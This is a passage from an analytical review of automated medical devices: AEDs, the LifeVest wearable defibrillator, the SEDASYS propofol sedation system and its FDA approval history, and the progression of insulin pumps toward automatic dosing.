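The most dramatic result in favour of fully automatic AEDs comes from two neighbouring communities whose emergency medical technicians used different devices. *In-Field Comparison between Fully Automatic and Semi-Automatic Defibrillators* reports that the fully automatic devices gave a shock 16.6 seconds after the technicians placed the leads properly, compared with 44.3 seconds for the semi-automatic ones. Of the patients treated with the fully automatic devices, 26 percent survived to leave hospital, compared with none of those treated with the semi-automatic ones.

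The faster shock cannot explain most of that difference. At 6 percent a minute, a further delay of 28 seconds would have reduced survival from 26 percent to about 25 percent. Such a large difference was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.04), so the groups must have been small. The comparison was not randomised, and although the two services had similar response times and shares of witnessed arrests, they may have differed in other ways, such as the care patients received afterwards.

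The semi-automatic devices were also better at detecting ventricular fibrillation, so the comparison tested two kinds of software as well as two ways of giving the shock. A service that chose the fully automatic devices for their speed might have missed more patients who needed a shock.

### Hospital wards

A person can contribute more on a heart ward, where staff can often read the rhythm and can see whether the patient is awake. The fully automatic defibrillators designed for hospitals can stay attached to a patient who has not collapsed, as an ICD does, so a mistaken shock may hit a conscious patient. *The Automatic External Cardioverter-Defibrillator*, a review of these devices, uses "automatic" only for those that need no operator and calls those with a button "automated".

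Hancock, Roebuck and colleagues (2006), in *Fully automatic external defibrillators in acute care*, studied 43 nurses and four doctors during a 2004 trial of fully automatic defibrillators in a British coronary care unit and cardiology ward. They interviewed staff before and after the trial. Earlier research had reported that the devices shortened the time to a shock and improved outcomes, but staff in the trial made limited use of them. The staff wanted to keep control of the decision, worried about safety and the psychological effect on patients, and lacked confidence in the technology.

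Interviews cannot show whether the staff were right about the risks. But their reluctance is easier to justify than similar reluctance about a public AED, because a trained nurse at the bedside can catch mistakes and give a shock quickly. At night, or on a ward where nobody is watching the monitor, the nurse may take much longer to arrive, which strengthens the case for an automatic shock.

### A button that holds off the shock

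The LifeVest is a wearable defibrillator, and the patient wearing it can hold off a shock by holding down its buttons. When the vest detects a dangerous rhythm, it vibrates against the skin and then sounds a siren that grows louder. A recorded voice warns bystanders not to touch the patient. If the patient faints and lets go of the buttons, the electrodes release a gel that improves contact with the skin, and the vest gives the shock.

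A shock is most likely to be a mistake, and most distressing, when the patient is awake. Holding the buttons shows that the patient is awake, so the design uses human input where it is most informative. The design fails when a wearer sleeps through the alarm, or is awake but panics or cannot find the buttons.

The VEST trial, published in 2018, tested the vest in people with weakened hearts who had recently left hospital after a heart attack. DINAMIT had found no overall survival benefit from implanting a defibrillator so early, and a vest offered protection without surgery. The investigators randomly assigned 1,524 people to the vest and 778 to usual care alone, and followed both groups for 90 days.

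| | Vest | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Died from an arrhythmia | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| Died from any cause | 3.1% | 4.9% |
| Received an appropriate shock from the vest | 1.3% | – |
| Received an inappropriate shock from the vest | 0.6% | – |

The difference in deaths from arrhythmia, the trial's main outcome, could have been due to chance. Fewer people in the vest group died overall, but this was not the main outcome, so it is weaker evidence of a benefit. The investigators could also have misclassified some causes of death, since it is often hard to tell whether someone who died at home had an arrhythmia.

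The vest delivered shocks automatically, but patients still had to put it on every day. Half of the vest group wore it for 18 hours a day or less, and only 12 of the 48 people in that group who died were wearing it at the time. The trial is therefore better evidence about prescribing a vest than about the value of its automatic shocks.

Inappropriate shocks were uncommon. In VEST, nine people (0.6 percent) received one in 90 days. In the WEARIT-II registry, published in 2015, ten of 2,000 wearers (0.5 percent) received one. If the risk stayed constant, the VEST figure would be about 2.4 percent a year, similar to the rate for modern ICDs with a single lead inside the heart. Electrodes on the skin pick up more interference from movement and muscle, so without its buttons the vest would probably give more inappropriate shocks than those ICDs.

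### Approval and guidelines

A single FDA approval can cover AEDs with and without a shock button, as with ZOLL's AED Plus. Innolitics' *Lifeline/ReviveR DDU-100, Lifeline/ReviveR AUTO DDU-120* reproduces the FDA's summary for six Defibtech models, which received premarket approval together in February 2018. Two of the six are fully automatic, including the DDU-120, a version of the semi-automatic DDU-100 without the shock button. The FDA had already cleared the DDU-120 through the 510(k) route in January 2013.

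The clinical evidence in the file concerns the shock itself. Defibtech showed that its waveform was almost identical to Philips's and relied on a published trial in which 115 patients in fibrillation received shocks from AEDs with that waveform or an older one. All six models use the same software to analyse the heart rhythm. The company did not have to show that patients did as well with an automatic shock as with one that a person delivered.

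It did test whether untrained people could use the AEDs, in four manikin studies with 82 participants. Nobody touched the manikin during a shock. The share of participants who delivered a shock ranged from 86.7 percent to 96.8 percent across the studies. The lowest figure must be 13 out of 15, and the study with 15 participants was the one for the fully automatic DDU-120. Two failures are too few to show that the DDU-120 was harder to use. But removing the button does not guarantee a shock, because users still have to turn the AED on and attach the pads. For the other fully automatic model, the summary refers to a report and lists no separate user study.

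Defibtech also analysed reports of harm from January 2014 to August 2016, which included 17 deaths. It attributed 12 of these to errors in use, most often poor battery maintenance. None of the listed causes was a shock to a bystander, although the FDA includes that among the possible harms of every model. The summary does not give the number of AEDs in use or separate the deaths by model, so it cannot show which kind is safer.

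The 2025 European resuscitation guidelines recommend AEDs without preferring fully automatic models or those with a shock button. Smyth and colleagues write that simulation studies suggest fully automatic AEDs "increase safety, reduce error and shorten time to defibrillation". They cite Hosmans and Monsieurs, but the students in the Beckers study were faster with the button. The guidelines also list failure to deliver an advised shock among the common errors in AED use, and a fully automatic model is best suited to prevent that error.

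The American guideline's section on defibrillation covers where to place the pads and when to give CPR before a shock, but contains no recommendation on whether the user or the AED should deliver the shock.

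## Whether an automatic stop can replace an expert operator: the SEDASYS sedation system

Ethicon Endo-Surgery, part of Johnson & Johnson, built SEDASYS, a machine that let a doctor and nurse without anaesthesia training sedate patients with propofol, an anaesthetic. Like an AED, it had to make up for expertise that its users lacked. An AED's software replaces the expert's judgement, but SEDASYS left the choice of dose to the team and protected the patient mainly by reducing or stopping the drug.

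The patients were healthy or mildly ill adults having a colonoscopy or an upper endoscopy, in which a doctor examines the gullet and stomach with a camera on a flexible tube. Traditionally, a nurse sedates these patients with midazolam and an opioid under the doctor's direction. Bonura, Soriani and colleagues (2026) report in *Sedation in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* that propofol acts within a minute and wears off in 3 to 15 minutes, so patients recover faster. But a dose slightly too high can stop the patient's breathing, and propofol, unlike midazolam and opioids, has no antidote.

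The American label therefore said that only people trained in general anaesthesia who were not also carrying out the procedure should give propofol for sedation. Gastroenterologists petitioned the FDA to remove that wording, and anaesthesiologists defended it before an advisory committee (American Society of Anesthesiologists, *ASA Testifies Before FDA on Safe Use of Propofol*, 2005).

### How SEDASYS limited the drug

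The clinician first entered a dose rate of up to 75 micrograms per kilogram per minute, or 6 milligrams a minute for an 80-kilogram patient. The machine calculated a loading dose from that rate and the patient's weight, gave it over three minutes, and then continued at the entered rate.

According to the FDA's summary of the evidence, the clinician had to wait three minutes between increases in the infusion rate, and the size of an increase depended on how responsive the patient was. The machine tested responsiveness by sounding a prompt and vibrating a handset that the patient had to squeeze. It also monitored oxygen, breathing, heart rate and blood pressure, and had two levels of alarm.

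| Alarm | Trigger | What happened to the propofol |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow | Blood oxygen down to 92 percent, or breathing slowing | The machine suspended it, then resumed at a lower rate once the reading recovered |
| Red | Blood oxygen down to 85 percent, or no breathing | The machine stopped it until a clinician restarted it |
| Red | Abnormal blood pressure or heart rate, fast breathing, or high exhaled carbon dioxide | It kept running unless a clinician stopped it |

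SEDASYS did not stop the propofol for low blood pressure, because low blood pressure can have causes for which reducing the drug may not be appropriate. The FDA gives the example of a vasovagal reaction, a reflex that slows the heart and lowers blood pressure. Ethicon limited the automatic stop to signs closely linked to over-sedation, much as some opioid pumps pause only when breathing or oxygen readings fall.

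After a yellow alarm, the machine delivered propofol without anyone's approval, but only at a lower rate than the clinician had chosen, and it could not raise the rate by itself. It also controlled only part of the sedation. Egan explains in *Computer-Assisted Personalized Sedation (CAPS)* that the propofol doses assumed the patient would also receive fentanyl, which strengthens propofol's effect. SEDASYS delivered only propofol, so it could not stop the fentanyl.

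Clinicians could also press a button for an extra dose if the patient was briefly uncomfortable. Each extra dose was 0.25 milligrams per kilogram, given over 10 to 30 seconds. The highest starting rate would take 3 minutes 20 seconds to deliver that much. The only firm limit was a 90-second wait between extra doses. If the patient had stopped breathing, the machine displayed a warning but still gave the dose. In the main trial, clinicians used the button in 77 percent of colonoscopies, and the extra doses made up 27 percent of the propofol given.

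The button was useful because a slow infusion cannot quickly relieve a moment of pain. But it let people without anaesthesia training override the stop, and the machine was needed because they lacked that training.

### The trial of 1,000 patients

Ethicon first ran two small studies, in the United States and Belgium. An anaesthesiologist operated the machine for 48 patients, and then endoscopy teams operated it for another 48. Low oxygen was rare in both groups, with no detectable difference between them. These studies came closest to comparing expert and non-expert operators, but they were far too small to reveal a rare failure, and an anaesthesiologist was always in the room to step in.

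The main trial, in 2007, randomly assigned 1,000 patients at eight sites to SEDASYS or to standard sedation with midazolam and an opioid, with no anaesthesiologist present. Its main measure combined how often, how far and for how long a patient's blood oxygen fell below 90 percent, ignoring falls of 15 seconds or less. For example, a patient who spent 20 seconds at 85 percent would score about 100.

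| | SEDASYS | Standard sedation |
|---|---|---|
| Average low-oxygen score, colonoscopy (*p* = 0.004) | 17.8 | 98.8 |
| Average low-oxygen score, upper endoscopy (*p* = 0.315) | 38.6 | 60.2 |
| Oxygen below 90 percent for over 15 seconds, colonoscopy | 5% | 15% |
| No breathing for over 30 seconds, colonoscopy | 35% | 33% |
| Average recovery time, colonoscopy | 2.7 minutes | 6.3 minutes |
| Deeper sedation than intended, all patients | 12 of 496 (2.4%) | 5 of 504 (1.0%) |

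Patients sedated with SEDASYS clearly had less low oxygen during colonoscopy than patients sedated without it. The result for upper endoscopy was inconclusive, partly because only 279 patients had one. Two sites had far more low oxygen than the others in both groups, and one of them accounted for about 70 percent of the total among colonoscopy patients sedated without SEDASYS. At the other six sites, the average low-oxygen scores for colonoscopy were about 2 with SEDASYS and 23 without it, and the FDA found that the difference was still statistically significant.

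It is harder to tell how much the automatic stop contributed. The two groups received different drugs, and probably different amounts of oxygen. Every patient got at least 2 litres a minute, but SEDASYS raised the flow to 8 when blood oxygen fell below 96 percent, and to 12 at 88 percent or less. Patients stopped breathing about equally often in both groups, so the extra oxygen may explain much of the difference. Extra oxygen protects a patient through a short pause in breathing whether or not the drug has stopped.

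Twelve SEDASYS patients became too deeply sedated, compared with five in the other group, but the difference could be due to chance (a simple comparison gives a *p* value of about 0.08). Five SEDASYS patients and one in the other group were briefly under general anaesthesia, according to FDA's *SEDASYS Computer-Assisted Personalized Sedation System* (2011).

Johnson & Johnson's *FDA Grants Premarket Approval (PMA) For The SEDASYS® System* (2013) credited the machine with reducing the risks of over-sedation, because patients' oxygen levels fell less often and less far, but the FDA listed more frequent over-sedation as the machine's main risk. Both descriptions fit the trial, since more patients were sedated more deeply than intended but fewer had low oxygen levels.

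None of the 496 SEDASYS patients had a serious adverse event, but that rules out only rates above about 1 in 165, at 95 percent confidence. Johnson & Johnson estimated that 15 million Americans were candidates for these procedures, so many people could have come to harm even at a much lower rate.

### Why the FDA said no in 2010

In May 2009 an FDA advisory panel voted 8 to 2 to recommend approval with conditions. All ten members wanted one person in the room whose only job was to monitor the machine and keep the patient's airway open. The panel liked the extra monitoring and oxygen. Concerns included over-sedation, the small number of study sites, the lack of a standard regimen in the comparison group, and the use of oxygen readings as a proxy for actual harm.

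The FDA rejected the machine anyway, in a letter of February 2010 and a formal denial that October. It had three safety concerns:

- The episodes of over-sedation did not justify letting a wider group of professionals give propofol than the drug's label allowed.
- Ethicon had proposed training staff to manage over-sedation but had not tested that training in a clinical study of patient outcomes.
- A course in advanced airway management, also untested in that way, was not enough to make propofol safe in the hands of people without training in general anaesthesia.

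Much of this concerned what happens after the machine stops the drug. As with a paused opioid pump, the drug already in the body keeps working, and someone may have to open the patient's airway or push air into the lungs. An anaesthetist can notice a breathing problem and do either of these things, but SEDASYS could only detect the problem, sound an alarm, stop the infusion and supply more oxygen.

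Ethicon replied that the five episodes of general anaesthesia were brief and that none of those patients stopped breathing or ran low on oxygen, which is reassuring about those five patients. It also argued that the trial had validated the training, because the investigators had received it beforehand and their patients did well. This argument is weak, because no SEDASYS patient in the trial had a serious adverse event, so the trial could hardly test whether the teams would cope with one.

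The FDA and Ethicon also disagreed about the comparison group. The FDA wanted to compare SEDASYS with propofol given without the machine by someone trained in general anaesthesia. Ethicon said it had chosen the right comparison, because SEDASYS would replace midazolam and opioids. Johnson & Johnson complained that, before the rejection, the agency had never asked for anaesthesiologists in the comparison group, according to *Johnson & Johnson and FDA Clash Over Rejection of Sedative* (Becker's ASC Review).

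That complaint may have been fair, but the best comparison depends on what a patient would otherwise receive. Ethicon's trial is informative for patients who would have had midazolam. But much of the machine's commercial appeal lay in doing without an anaesthesia professional, which would cut the cost of sedation from $2,000 to $150–$200 a procedure, according to Engadget's *J&J's anesthesia-bot loses against its human counterparts* (2016). The FDA was asking for the evidence relevant to patients who would otherwise have had an anaesthesiologist.

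According to Tsikitas's *FDA Rejects Sedasys Computer-Assisted Propofol Sedation System*, a Johnson & Johnson spokeswoman said the rejection did not mean the FDA had found SEDASYS unsafe or ineffective. Ethicon appealed, and the FDA scheduled an independent panel to hear the dispute on 14 December 2011. Ethicon withdrew its appeal about two weeks before that date, and the FDA cancelled the hearing.

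### The anaesthesiologists' objections

The American Society of Anesthesiologists supported the FDA's rejection of SEDASYS. It had told the agency that the machine had too little safety data, that its measurements of oxygen and exhaled carbon dioxide had limitations, and that it could neither prevent nor manage loss of consciousness, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *ASA Responds to FDA's Rejection of Johnson & Johnson's Computer-Assisted Anesthesia Device*.

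The third objection was the most serious. The American Society of Anesthesiologists worried in its *Advisory on Granting Privileges for Deep Sedation to Non-Anesthesiologist Sedation Practitioners* (2010) that people from other professions might not recognise that sedation can gradually deepen into general anaesthesia. In another statement, the society expects anyone who gives deep sedation to be able to rescue a patient from general anaesthesia. SEDASYS aimed only for moderate sedation, but the trial showed that some patients would become more deeply sedated.

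Johnson & Johnson argued that the machine might be safer than a person because it relied on vital signs instead of a hunch, according to New Pittsburgh Courier's *Healthcare innovation threatens anesthesiologists* (2015). This is a reasonable argument for automatic monitoring, since a machine does not get distracted, but it is not a response to the objection about rescue. Egan defended the system on the grounds that over-sedation was rare in the trial and caused no breathing or heart complications in the SEDASYS group.

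Both sides had money at stake. Anaesthesiologists, who lobbied against the machine, earned a median of $277,000 a year, according to the New Pittsburgh Courier. Egan, an anaesthesiologist, had received consulting fees from Ethicon, and the trial's principal investigator was a paid consultant to the company by 2013. The profession was also divided. Steven Shafer, a prominent Stanford anaesthesiologist, chaired the panel that guided the machine's development, according to the medical blog KevinMD (2013). The post suggested that severe harm might be rare in well-chosen patients, but that only larger studies could establish the risk.

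### Approval with an anaesthetist on site

The FDA approved SEDASYS on 3 May 2013, for both colonoscopy and upper endoscopy. It now accepted a training programme that an independent body had developed, with simulated emergencies. The person giving the sedation had to complete such training and take no part in the procedure. The FDA therefore allowed the machine to replace an expert at the controls, but only if an anaesthesia professional was on site and immediately available.

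After the FDA approved SEDASYS, the American Society of Anesthesiologists set up a committee to review the restrictions and planned to discuss supervision and training with Johnson & Johnson, according to Becker's ASC Review's *ASA Launches Response to FDA's Approval of SEDASYS Sedation System*.

The FDA would use two further studies to decide whether it could drop the requirement for an anaesthetist on site. In the first, researchers would record how trained teams responded to alarms during 866 procedures. The FDA expected a response every time, and a single confirmed failure would have been enough to keep the requirement.

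The second study would count how often an anaesthesia professional had to rescue a patient after the endoscopy team had failed to. It would enrol 7,430 patients, about 15 times as many as had received SEDASYS in the main trial. The restriction would stay in place after two rescues, or after one if poor training had caused it. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, researchers would expect about seven rescues and would have about a 0.5 percent chance of seeing no more than one. Passing would have been strong evidence that teams could manage without an anaesthetist nearby.

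Neither study produced that evidence. FDA's *Post-Approval Studies (PAS) Database* lists both as terminated, probably because Johnson & Johnson had stopped selling the machine.

### Why Johnson & Johnson withdrew it

The company announced the withdrawal in March 2016, saying that Ethicon wanted to focus on products with better growth prospects, according to Gapinski's *Ethicon Pulling Sedasys Anesthesia System*. Johnson & Johnson was also restructuring its medical device business and planned to cut about 3,000 jobs there. Gizmodo reports that only four hospitals were using SEDASYS in mid-2015. A company insider cited in Becker's ASC Review's *J&J drops Sedasys automated sedation system* said that sales had fallen short of expectations.

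At least one hospital got good results with SEDASYS. *One year experience with computer-assisted propofol sedation for colonoscopy* (Lin, La Selva and colleagues, 2017) compared 2,677 SEDASYS patients at a Seattle medical centre with 2,286 who had midazolam and fentanyl. Recovery took an average of 31 minutes with SEDASYS and 46 with the other drugs, and 83 percent of SEDASYS patients were awake when they reached the recovery unit, compared with 49 percent of the others. The study was retrospective, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Much of the benefit probably came from propofol itself, which an anaesthetist could also have given.

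In *Recent advances in intravenous anesthesia and anesthetics*, Mahmoud and Mason (2018) blame the failure of SEDASYS on three limitations. The machine could automatically lower the dose but not raise it, its dosing schedule was too slow for busy endoscopy units, and the FDA had limited it to moderate sedation, which left patients and clinicians dissatisfied. Procedures in Ethicon's two early studies lasted less than seven minutes on average, so a three-minute loading dose added a substantial delay. In *SEDASYS®, airway, oxygenation, and ventilation*, Goudra, Singh and Chandrasekhara (2014) had warned that endoscopy often requires deep sedation and that the machine might even raise costs.

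Some of these commercial problems came from safety rules. To win approval, Ethicon had made the machine unable to raise the dose, according to *Case study*, an analysis of the failure by the US government's National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics. The analysis also attributes the failure to opposition from anaesthesiologists and the small number of procedures for which hospitals could use the machine. The requirement for an anaesthesia professional on site must have reduced the savings too, especially for clinics that did not already employ one.

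SEDASYS had one serious recall, in May 2015, listed in a database run by investigative journalists (ICIJ, *Recall of Device Recall SEDASYS*). Some hospitals had cleaned the control unit by methods that the instructions did not specify, and the plastic had deteriorated. The fault did not involve the automatic stop, and Ethicon did not mention the fault when explaining why it withdrew SEDASYS. Poor sales probably ended the research that could have shown whether the system was safe without an anaesthetist nearby, but they are not evidence that it harmed patients.

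### What endoscopy teams use now

Most comparable systems assist an expert instead of replacing one. In target-controlled infusion, a pump uses the patient's age, weight and other details to calculate the infusion rate that should produce a chosen drug concentration. Mahmoud and Mason described this in 2018 as routine in many countries, though not in the United States. The usual version receives no feedback from the patient, so a clinician must keep checking the patient and adjusting the target. Closed-loop versions, which the FDA's 2023 guidance covers, can raise or lower the dose. *Revolutionising Sedation* describes one, the Hybrid Sedation System, which includes decision support for anaesthesiologists.

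Newer software can also help monitor the quality of sedation. In a randomised trial published in 2022, *Evaluating the effect of an artificial intelligence system*, patients woke and recovered faster and had fewer adverse events when staff used a system called ENDOANGEL. Bonura and colleagues expect artificial intelligence to support clinicians during endoscopy rather than replace them.

Some hospitals train people who are not anaesthesiologists to give propofol without a machine like SEDASYS. *Feasibility and Safety Profile of Non‐anesthesiologist‐administered Propofol During Colorectal Endoscopic Submucosal Dissection*, a 2026 study of 454 procedures, describes a hospital where gastroenterologists first had to attend an anaesthesiologist's lecture and pass an assessment. During the procedures, a second doctor and a nurse gave the drug and monitored the patient. Bonura and colleagues cite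 a study of more than 12,000 procedures performed after a European training programme. Adverse events from sedation were very rare in that study, and the endoscopy team managed all of them.

A different drug may also make rescue easier. In several trials, remimazolam, a short-acting relative of midazolam, sedated patients about as successfully as propofol, with fewer breathing problems. If a patient becomes too deeply sedated, the team can stop the drug and also give an antidote.

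## Whether evidence for automatic stopping supports automatic delivery: insulin pumps

SEDASYS could lower a patient's dose but never raise it. Insulin pumps began with a similar restriction, since their first automatic feature could only stop insulin. Over the next decade, the FDA allowed pumps to raise the dose automatically and then to give extra doses as well. Insulin pumps are therefore a good test of whether evidence that a machine can safely stop a treatment also supports letting it deliver one.

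People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that moves glucose from the blood into the body's cells. An insulin pump supplies a slow background flow of insulin through the skin. The wearer adds larger doses for meals and correction doses to bring down high glucose. Many pumps also receive a reading every five minutes from a glucose sensor under the skin. A reading below 70 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) is low, and most trials use 70 to 180 mg/dL as the target range.

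Too much insulin can kill within hours by depriving the brain of glucose. According to *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes*, a 2011 review, low glucose that lasts two to four hours may cause seizures, and the body's defences against low glucose are weaker at night, when the wearer may also sleep through an alarm.

Too little insulin usually does harm more slowly. Glucose rises, and the body breaks down fat for fuel, which produces acids called ketones. If ketones build up for long enough, the patient develops ketoacidosis, which can also be fatal. Pumps contain only rapid-acting insulin, so the wearer has no long-acting insulin in their body when the flow stops. Still, the danger normally takes hours to develop, compared with minutes for an interrupted vasopressor.

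### Four steps towards automatic delivery

The table shows what the FDA allowed at each step. The dates are for the United States.

| Step | What the pump may do | What the user still does | Main clinical evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold suspend (Medtronic, 2013) | Stop insulin at a set low reading, then resume | Sets every dose, treats low glucose | Two studies in clinics |
| Predictive suspend (Medtronic, 2016; Tandem, 2018) | Stop insulin before glucose gets low | The same | For Tandem, a randomised crossover trial of 103 people |
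| Automatic background insulin (Medtronic, 2016) | Raise, lower or stop the background flow | Enters meals, approves correction doses, calibrates the sensor | A trial of 123 people without a control group, and a sensor study of 89 |
| Automatic correction doses (Tandem, 2019; Medtronic, 2023) | Also give extra doses for high glucose | Enters meals | For Tandem, a randomised trial of 168 people |

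The evidence did not get steadily stronger as pumps automated more of the treatment. No randomised trial supported the first pump that could raise the dose automatically, but one did support the first that could give correction doses automatically.

### How threshold suspend works

Medtronic's MiniMed 530G was the first pump sold in the United States with threshold suspend. The wearer chooses a threshold between 60 and 90 mg/dL. When the sensor reading falls that low, the pump sounds an alarm, and the wearer can accept the stop or cancel it. If nobody responds, the pump stops insulin for two hours and then resumes at the programmed background rate. It cannot stop automatically again for the next four hours, even if glucose is still low.

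The four-hour rule prevents a faulty sensor from depriving an unresponsive person of insulin all night. But a wearer who acknowledges each alarm can go much longer with almost no insulin, receiving as little as five minutes of delivery between two-hour stops. The FDA notes that the user guide for the later 630G, which uses the same rules, includes a warning that prolonged stops raise the risk of ketoacidosis.

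SEDASYS needed a clinician to restart the drug after a serious alarm, but there may be nobody awake to restart an insulin pump. Threshold suspend therefore already includes some automatic delivery, because the pump resumes a potentially lethal drug without anyone confirming it, though at a rate the wearer chose in advance.

According to the FDA's summary, the original approval in September 2013 relied on two studies in clinics, one testing the sensor's accuracy and the other testing threshold suspend. A larger trial in patients' homes had already finished, but the agency formally reviewed it only in 2015, when Medtronic applied to add the results to the pump's label.

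### ASPIRE In-Home

That trial was ASPIRE In-Home, which Bergenstal, Klonoff and colleagues (2013) reported in *Threshold-Based Insulin-Pump Interruption for Reduction of Hypoglycemia*. They randomly assigned 247 people with type 1 diabetes to use a pump and sensor for three months, either with or without threshold suspend. Participants qualified only if they had at least two episodes of low glucose at night during a trial run of two to four weeks. Medtronic paid for the study, and its employees helped analyse the data.

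The main measure of benefit combined how far the sensor reading fell below 65 mg/dL at night with how long it stayed there. For example, 30 minutes at 55 mg/dL scores 300 (10 mg/dL below the threshold × 30 minutes).

| | Threshold suspend (121 people) | Control (126 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score per night-time episode | 980 | 1,568 |
| Average length of an episode | 85 minutes | 119 minutes |
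| Average lowest reading | 50.4 mg/dL | 48.8 mg/dL |
| Night-time episodes per person per week | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| Severe low glucose (coma, seizure or medical help) | 0 | 4 |
| Ketoacidosis | 0 | 0 |

The average score was 37.5 percent lower with threshold suspend. Most of that reduction came from shorter episodes, because the lowest readings hardly differed. Insulin already under the skin keeps working after the pump stops, so stopping the pump once glucose is low can do little to limit how far it falls. Episodes were also about a third less frequent. With the lower average score and fewer episodes combined, people with threshold suspend had less than half as much low glucose at night as the control group.

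The four severe episodes are weaker evidence than they seem. If threshold suspend made no difference, there would still be about a 7 percent chance of all four occurring in the control group. Only one clearly began between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m., when participants with the feature had to keep it on, though most also left it on for much of the day. In another episode, the sensor reading never fell below 76 mg/dL, so a pump with the usual threshold of 70 would not have stopped insulin delivery.

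Wearers also ended many of the stops early. At night, 43 percent of stops lasted less than five minutes, and the wearer must have responded to these because this pump could not end a stop early by itself. About 20 percent lasted the full two hours, and these are the best test of what the pump can do alone.

### Whether stopping insulin caused harm

Bergenstal and colleagues concluded that threshold suspend reduced low glucose at night without worsening overall control. They judged overall control by HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over about three months, which barely changed in either group.

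The FDA was more cautious about the same trial. It said that three months of mostly night-time use was too short to show the full effect on HbA1c, and that ketones were more common with threshold suspend. Daily urine tests were negative for ketones 94.8 percent of the time with threshold suspend and 96.2 percent without it. Four people with threshold suspend and two without it had severe high glucose. Nobody was diagnosed with ketoacidosis, but researchers did not always take the blood tests that would have detected a mild case.

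Some of the ketone evidence is thin. People with nausea, vomiting or abdominal pain had 24 ketone readings in the threshold suspend group and three in the control group, but 15 of the 24 came from one person with gallstones. The FDA was also strict about evidence of benefit. It would not accept the sensor readings as proof of fewer clinical episodes of low glucose, and it approved the pump only as a backup for people who could not respond to the alarm.

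The FDA repeated its caution about ketones when it approved the 630G in August 2016, but took a more relaxed view the following month in its summary for the 670G, a later Medtronic pump. The summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *MiniMed 670G System*, cited the ASPIRE application as having demonstrated that a two-hour stop was unlikely to cause significant ketoacidosis, even if the patient's glucose was normal or high when the pump stopped. The trial supports that conclusion reasonably well, with 1,873 two-hour stops and no known case. But few of those stops probably began when glucose was high, so the trial is less informative about the worst kind of mistake, which is stopping insulin when glucose is already high.

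### Stopping before glucose gets low

The obvious improvement was to stop the insulin sooner. According to *Severe Hypoglycemia*, a 2020 review of the problem in children and adolescents, Medtronic's predictive version stops insulin if the glucose reading is within 70 mg/dL of the wearer's low limit and is likely to come within 20 mg/dL of it in the next half hour. Tandem, a rival manufacturer, used a simpler rule in its Basal-IQ pump. The pump stops insulin when it predicts a reading below 80 mg/dL within 30 minutes, according to *Ramadan fasting and type 1 diabetes*, a case report. It resumes as soon as the trend reverses, and it can stop insulin for no more than two hours in any two and a half hours.

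In Tandem's crossover trial, published in 2018, people spent 2.6 percent of the time below 70 mg/dL with predictive suspend and 3.2 percent with the same kind of pump and sensor without it. Average glucose was about the same. Earlier stops also tend to be shorter. *Predictive Low-Glucose Suspend Necessitates Less Carbohydrate Supplementation to Rescue Hypoglycemia* describes 52 stops in ten people that averaged 41 minutes, with no low glucose. However, the researchers excluded stops during which people needed to eat sugar, so the result overstates how well the pump performed.

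Predictive suspend introduces a new kind of needless stop, because some falls in glucose would have levelled out without help. A needless stop usually causes a modest rise in glucose. Like threshold suspend, predictive suspend can only take away insulin that the wearer has already programmed.

### The 2016 approval

Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, approved on 28 September 2016, could also add insulin. Medtronic (2016) called it the first hybrid closed-loop system approved anywhere, and part of a "phased approach" to full automation. In a hybrid system, the pump adjusts the background flow of insulin while the wearer still gives the doses for meals.

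The main trial had no control group. It enrolled people aged 14 to 75 who already used a pump. They spent two weeks with all the automatic features off and then about three months with the automatic mode available. For six days they lived in a hotel, ate what they liked and exercised for at least four hours a day, to strain the system. Everyone had to have a companion close enough to hear the alarms at night.

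| | Two weeks without automation | Three months with the system |
|---|---|---|
| Time at 70 mg/dL or below | 5.9% | 3.3% |
| Time in the target range | 66.7% | 72.2% |
| Time above 180 mg/dL | 27.4% | 24.5% |
| Severe low glucose | 0 | 0 |
| Ketoacidosis | 0 | 0 |

HbA1c fell from 7.4 to 6.9 percent, which is a good result, but the study had no control group, so nobody can tell how much of the change came from the pump. People in a trial often improve because they are paying more attention to their diabetes. The FDA said the study was descriptive, tested no hypothesis and was not designed to compare the pump with other treatments.

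The study was also too small to reveal much about rare, serious harms. None of the 123 people had severe low glucose during three months of follow-up, but that result is consistent, at 95 percent confidence, with a true rate of up to about one episode per ten people a year. The control group in ASPIRE had 1.3 episodes per ten people a year, and those participants were especially prone to low glucose.

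There were 24 episodes of severe high glucose, seven of them in the two weeks before automation began. Infusion set problems caused 11 of the 24, and a software fault that ran down the pump's backup battery caused five. Medtronic fixed the fault before approval.

In its approval order, FDA (2016) did require a one-year controlled safety study, to begin after the pump went on sale. Its 2018 approval for children aged 7 to 13 relied on another trial without a control group, of 105 children (FDA).

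### Limits on automatic doses

The FDA could accept this evidence more easily because the 670G could do only limited harm. It could raise the background flow of insulin only up to a limit, and it could not give a correction dose automatically, according to diaTribe's *The FDA Approves Medtronic’s MiniMed 670G Hybrid Closed Loop System*. If glucose went above 150 mg/dL, the pump might suggest a correction dose, but the wearer was supposed to do a fingerstick blood test first. The pump aimed for 120 mg/dL, which left some room for error above the low range.

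Errors were more dangerous for very small patients. The approval order barred the pump for children under 7 and for anyone who needed less than 8 units of insulin a day, because Medtronic had found that it might not be safe for them. The FDA approved a successor, the 770G, in August 2020. According to Innolitics' *MiniMed 770G System*, the agency had given it priority because children aged 2 to 6 had no approved alternative.

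Automatic delivery depends on the sensor, so the 670G had rules for when to stop relying on it. The wearer had to calibrate the sensor with a fingerstick at least every 12 hours (FDA). If the sensor's readings disagreed with the fingerstick, or stopped for more than five minutes, the pump switched to a fixed background flow of insulin. It did the same if it had been giving unusually high or low amounts. If the wearer had not fixed the problem within 90 minutes, the pump returned to manual operation at the rates the wearer had programmed.

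This fallback keeps insulin flowing, because stopping it whenever the sensor failed would expose the wearer to ketoacidosis. A steady flow is also risky, since it may not match the wearer's needs at the time. In the main trial, one person had severe high glucose because the fallback rate was too low.

The label also told wearers not to base treatment decisions on the sensor's readings, although the pump used them to adjust insulin every five minutes. The difference makes some sense, because a wearer who trusts one bad reading may give a large dose at once, while the pump makes a small change and takes another reading five minutes later. That protects against a single bad reading, but not against a sensor that stays wrong for an hour.

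### One night on two pumps

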